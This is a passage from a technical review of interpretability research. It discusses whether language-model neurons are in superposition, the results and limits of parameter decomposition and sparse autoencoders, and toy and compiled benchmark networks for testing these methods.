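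By contrast, each neuron in the toy network trained on the fourth power of the error serves 10 to 12 unrelated functions and writes to all of their outputs whenever it is active. If the late-2026 findings hold, the MLP layers of language models seldom share neurons in this way. A method's success or failure on such a network would then matter less than it seemed to.

The evidence for clean neurons is also limited. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Cammarata's view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a 4.8% rise was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the pretraining compute. Written descriptions of neurons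 predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A list that long would not be easy to understand even if each neuron had only one job. The reply didn't test the 90% figure; that test was planned as the next step.

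Mechanisms may also involve many neurons even if each neuron is easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone still has to work out which neurons act together, and parameter decomposition is designed to do that.

### Superposition outside the neurons

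The residual stream is a better candidate for superposition. The one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens but only 256 residual stream dimensions, so the tokens' directions have to overlap. This overlap explains why the weight from "IN" to "utions" is large even though it is harmful. If training had set each such weight separately, there would have been no reason for this one to be large.

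Linsefors (2026) combines the two views in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer but not in its MLP neurons, because the residual stream has more need for compression and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons. The VPD result is weak support, because VPD may have missed rare mechanisms or merged several into one subcomponent.

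On this view, results from the simplest toy network apply best to language models. The toy model of superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, as a language model's residual stream does, and SPD recovered the columns of the toy model's weight matrix. The compressed computation model and its successor involve computing more functions than they have neurons, which language models may rarely do.

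Even the simplest toy network rests on the assumption that a feature is a direction whose strength shows how far the feature is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks on their own but towards an unrelated third task when added together. Because Hewitt found these vectors by training, their effects may depend on responses that ordinary text never triggers. They are better evidence about the effects of intervening on a model than about how the model represents its own features.

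### The precedent of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have already taken sparse autoencoders from toy data to large models. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge used one to recover the known features of artificial data, but their results on a small language model were much less clear. Sharkey and Braun later helped develop APD. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues obtained interpretable features from a one-layer model. In 2024, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4.

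Some of the early problems with autoencoders were engineering problems. Up to 90% of the features in a large autoencoder could permanently stop activating during training, and OpenAI's changes reduced this to 7%. It would therefore be premature to dismiss parameter decomposition because VPD scored poorly on two larger models in Cao and colleagues' comparison.

Scaling up did not settle whether the features were the right ones. About 12 million of the 34 million features in the Claude autoencoder were ever active, and its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Google's Gemma Scope project released more than 400 autoencoders with a warning that learning 30 million features would not show that a model has that many.

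The practical record of sparse autoencoders in 2026 is mixed. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. A person read the features it relied on and removed those unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76% in one small model, while removing the same number of random features made no difference. On a steering benchmark, however, sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting the model. Choosing the features with supervised labels improved steering considerably, but prompting was still better. Ordinary supervised classifiers were also better on average than sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts named in advance.

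The 2022 toy result was reasonable evidence that the method could be made to work on large models, but it did not show that absorption would occur or how much the learned features would depend on the autoencoder's size. It is also a favourable example, since the Local Interaction Basis showed some promise on small networks but failed on language models. Parameter decomposition has an extra risk, because ASPD reached larger models by dropping the requirements meant to keep the components faithful.

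### Networks between toys and language models

Compiled and specially trained transformers could fill part of the gap. They have attention layers and perform multi-step computations, and their designers know what each part is for. Transformers compiled with Tracr implement a program exactly, but they have no superposition because every variable has its own dimensions.

InterpBench obtains more natural weights by training a transformer to respond as a chosen program would when some of its activations are replaced with those from another input. Suppose the program adds a and b, then adds c to the result. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sums are 3 and 9. While the network runs on the first input, the researchers replace the activations of the part that should hold the sum with those from the second input, and train the network to answer 9 + 3 = 12. They also replace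 the activations of parts that the program doesn't use, and train the network to still answer 6.

This procedure gives each part of the network a known role but doesn't fix how the part computes its result. We could therefore use InterpBench's answer key to check whether a decomposition finds the right attention heads and layers in the right order, but not whether it splits a matrix into the right rank-one pieces.

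The InterpBench paper uses its benchmark to score methods that search for circuits. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published scores for APD, SPD or VPD on InterpBench or Tracr networks. The nearest test is Christensen and Smith's, on an induction transformer whose mechanism they inferred from the task and checked mainly by ablation.

Neither kind of network has a known amount of interference, so neither could be used to test whether parameter decomposition separates a network's circuits from interference. Shi and colleagues found in September 2026 that this test was missing. The network that Olah, Turner and Conerly trained to compute ReLU(Ax + v) might make it possible. They chose the matrix A, so the difference between A and the network's learned connections measures the interference.

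Scoring a decomposition of that network would still not be straightforward. Parameter decomposition assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, an assumption that Olah and colleagues question. In the toy model of superposition, the interference between two features is the dot product of their columns, so it belongs to neither mechanism alone and has no obvious place in a list of separate components.
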